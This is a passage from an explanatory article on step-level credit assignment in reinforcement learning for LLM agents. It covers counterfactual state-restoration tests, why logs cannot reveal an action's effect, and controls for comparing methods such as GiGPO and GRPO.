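A method that trains better agents has not necessarily found the steps that mattered. In Wang's placebo experiments, for example, random words improved the agent more than correct descriptions of what it would see next. GiGPO trained much better agents than GRPO, but it was barely better than chance at locating the decisive error.

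An experimenter can find out whether a step caused success by using Zhang's test from the first section, which restores the state before the step and compares the original action with an alternative. If both attempts continue with the same policy, step limit, scoring and sources of randomness, the average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect compared with that alternative. In the earlier search example, where a good query leads to success 80% of the time and a poor one 20%, the good query's credit is +0.6 compared with a poor query but +0.3 compared with the model's usual mixture of the two, so researchers have to report which comparison they used.

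Text logs can't always replace this experiment. In the earlier coupon example, the agent clicks only during a sale, which the log doesn't record, and every attempt succeeds. The table shows what each choice would lead to in two possible worlds, with 1 for success:

| | Sale, click | Sale, skip | No sale, click | No sale, skip | Average effect of clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
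| Second world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The agent only makes the choices in the first and last columns, where the two worlds are identical, so even a million more attempts by the same agent would not distinguish them. We could distinguish them by restoring a page with a sale and making the agent skip the button. The attempt would fail in the first world and succeed in the second.

To estimate an action's effect from logs, the record has to include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and the agent has to have tried both actions in the same situation. Adding the missing screenshots to the log wouldn't be enough here, because this agent never skips during a sale.

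GiGPO compares steps taken from the same state. This meets the second condition when the attempts took different actions there, but it may not meet the first. For example, two shopping agents on the same page can have different notes in their context, and those notes may affect both what they click and whether they succeed.

Feeding the same text back into a model may not reproduce its exact internal state, even when there is no environment to restore. Zhang therefore recommends repeating nominally identical continuations to see how much their outcomes differ. If they differ by 5 percentage points on average, an estimated effect of 3 points is weak evidence of a real effect.

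### How papers compare methods

Showing that step-level credit trains better agents requires a different experiment that changes only the credit rule. Zhang says the base model, data, optimiser, number of attempts, task version and scoring must all match. Another control, suggested by Wang's placebos, is to shuffle the step credits within each attempt. If the agent improves just as much with shuffled credits, the gain didn't come from crediting the right steps.

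For a survey of credit assignment, Zhang checked whether each of 42 papers reported a matched baseline, equal budgets, a test of the credit rule by itself, the uncertainty of its results, the extra computation, and how it restored earlier states. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the 27 on single- or multi-agent systems reported repeated training runs. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. Zhang doesn't rank the methods, because their published gains come from different models, tasks and budgets and can't be compared.

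Evaluation settings can also change a result. The score of Pu and colleagues' trained agent rose from 79.5% to 83.2% when the test allowed twice as many steps and a longer context, with slightly different sampling settings. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes measuring the success of agents trained with either GRPO or GiGPO at different numbers of attempts and different step limits. This would show whether one method is better across these settings or only at the ones its developers chose.

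Equal compute is the hardest condition to meet, and it can reverse the result. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics experiment, step-level credit performed slightly better than GRPO after the same number of updates but much worse after the same number of generated tokens. Zhang found no paper that systematically tests whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more attempts with coarse credit or fewer attempts with finer credit. Zhang's survey includes the conjecture that finer credit becomes worth the extra compute as tasks get longer.
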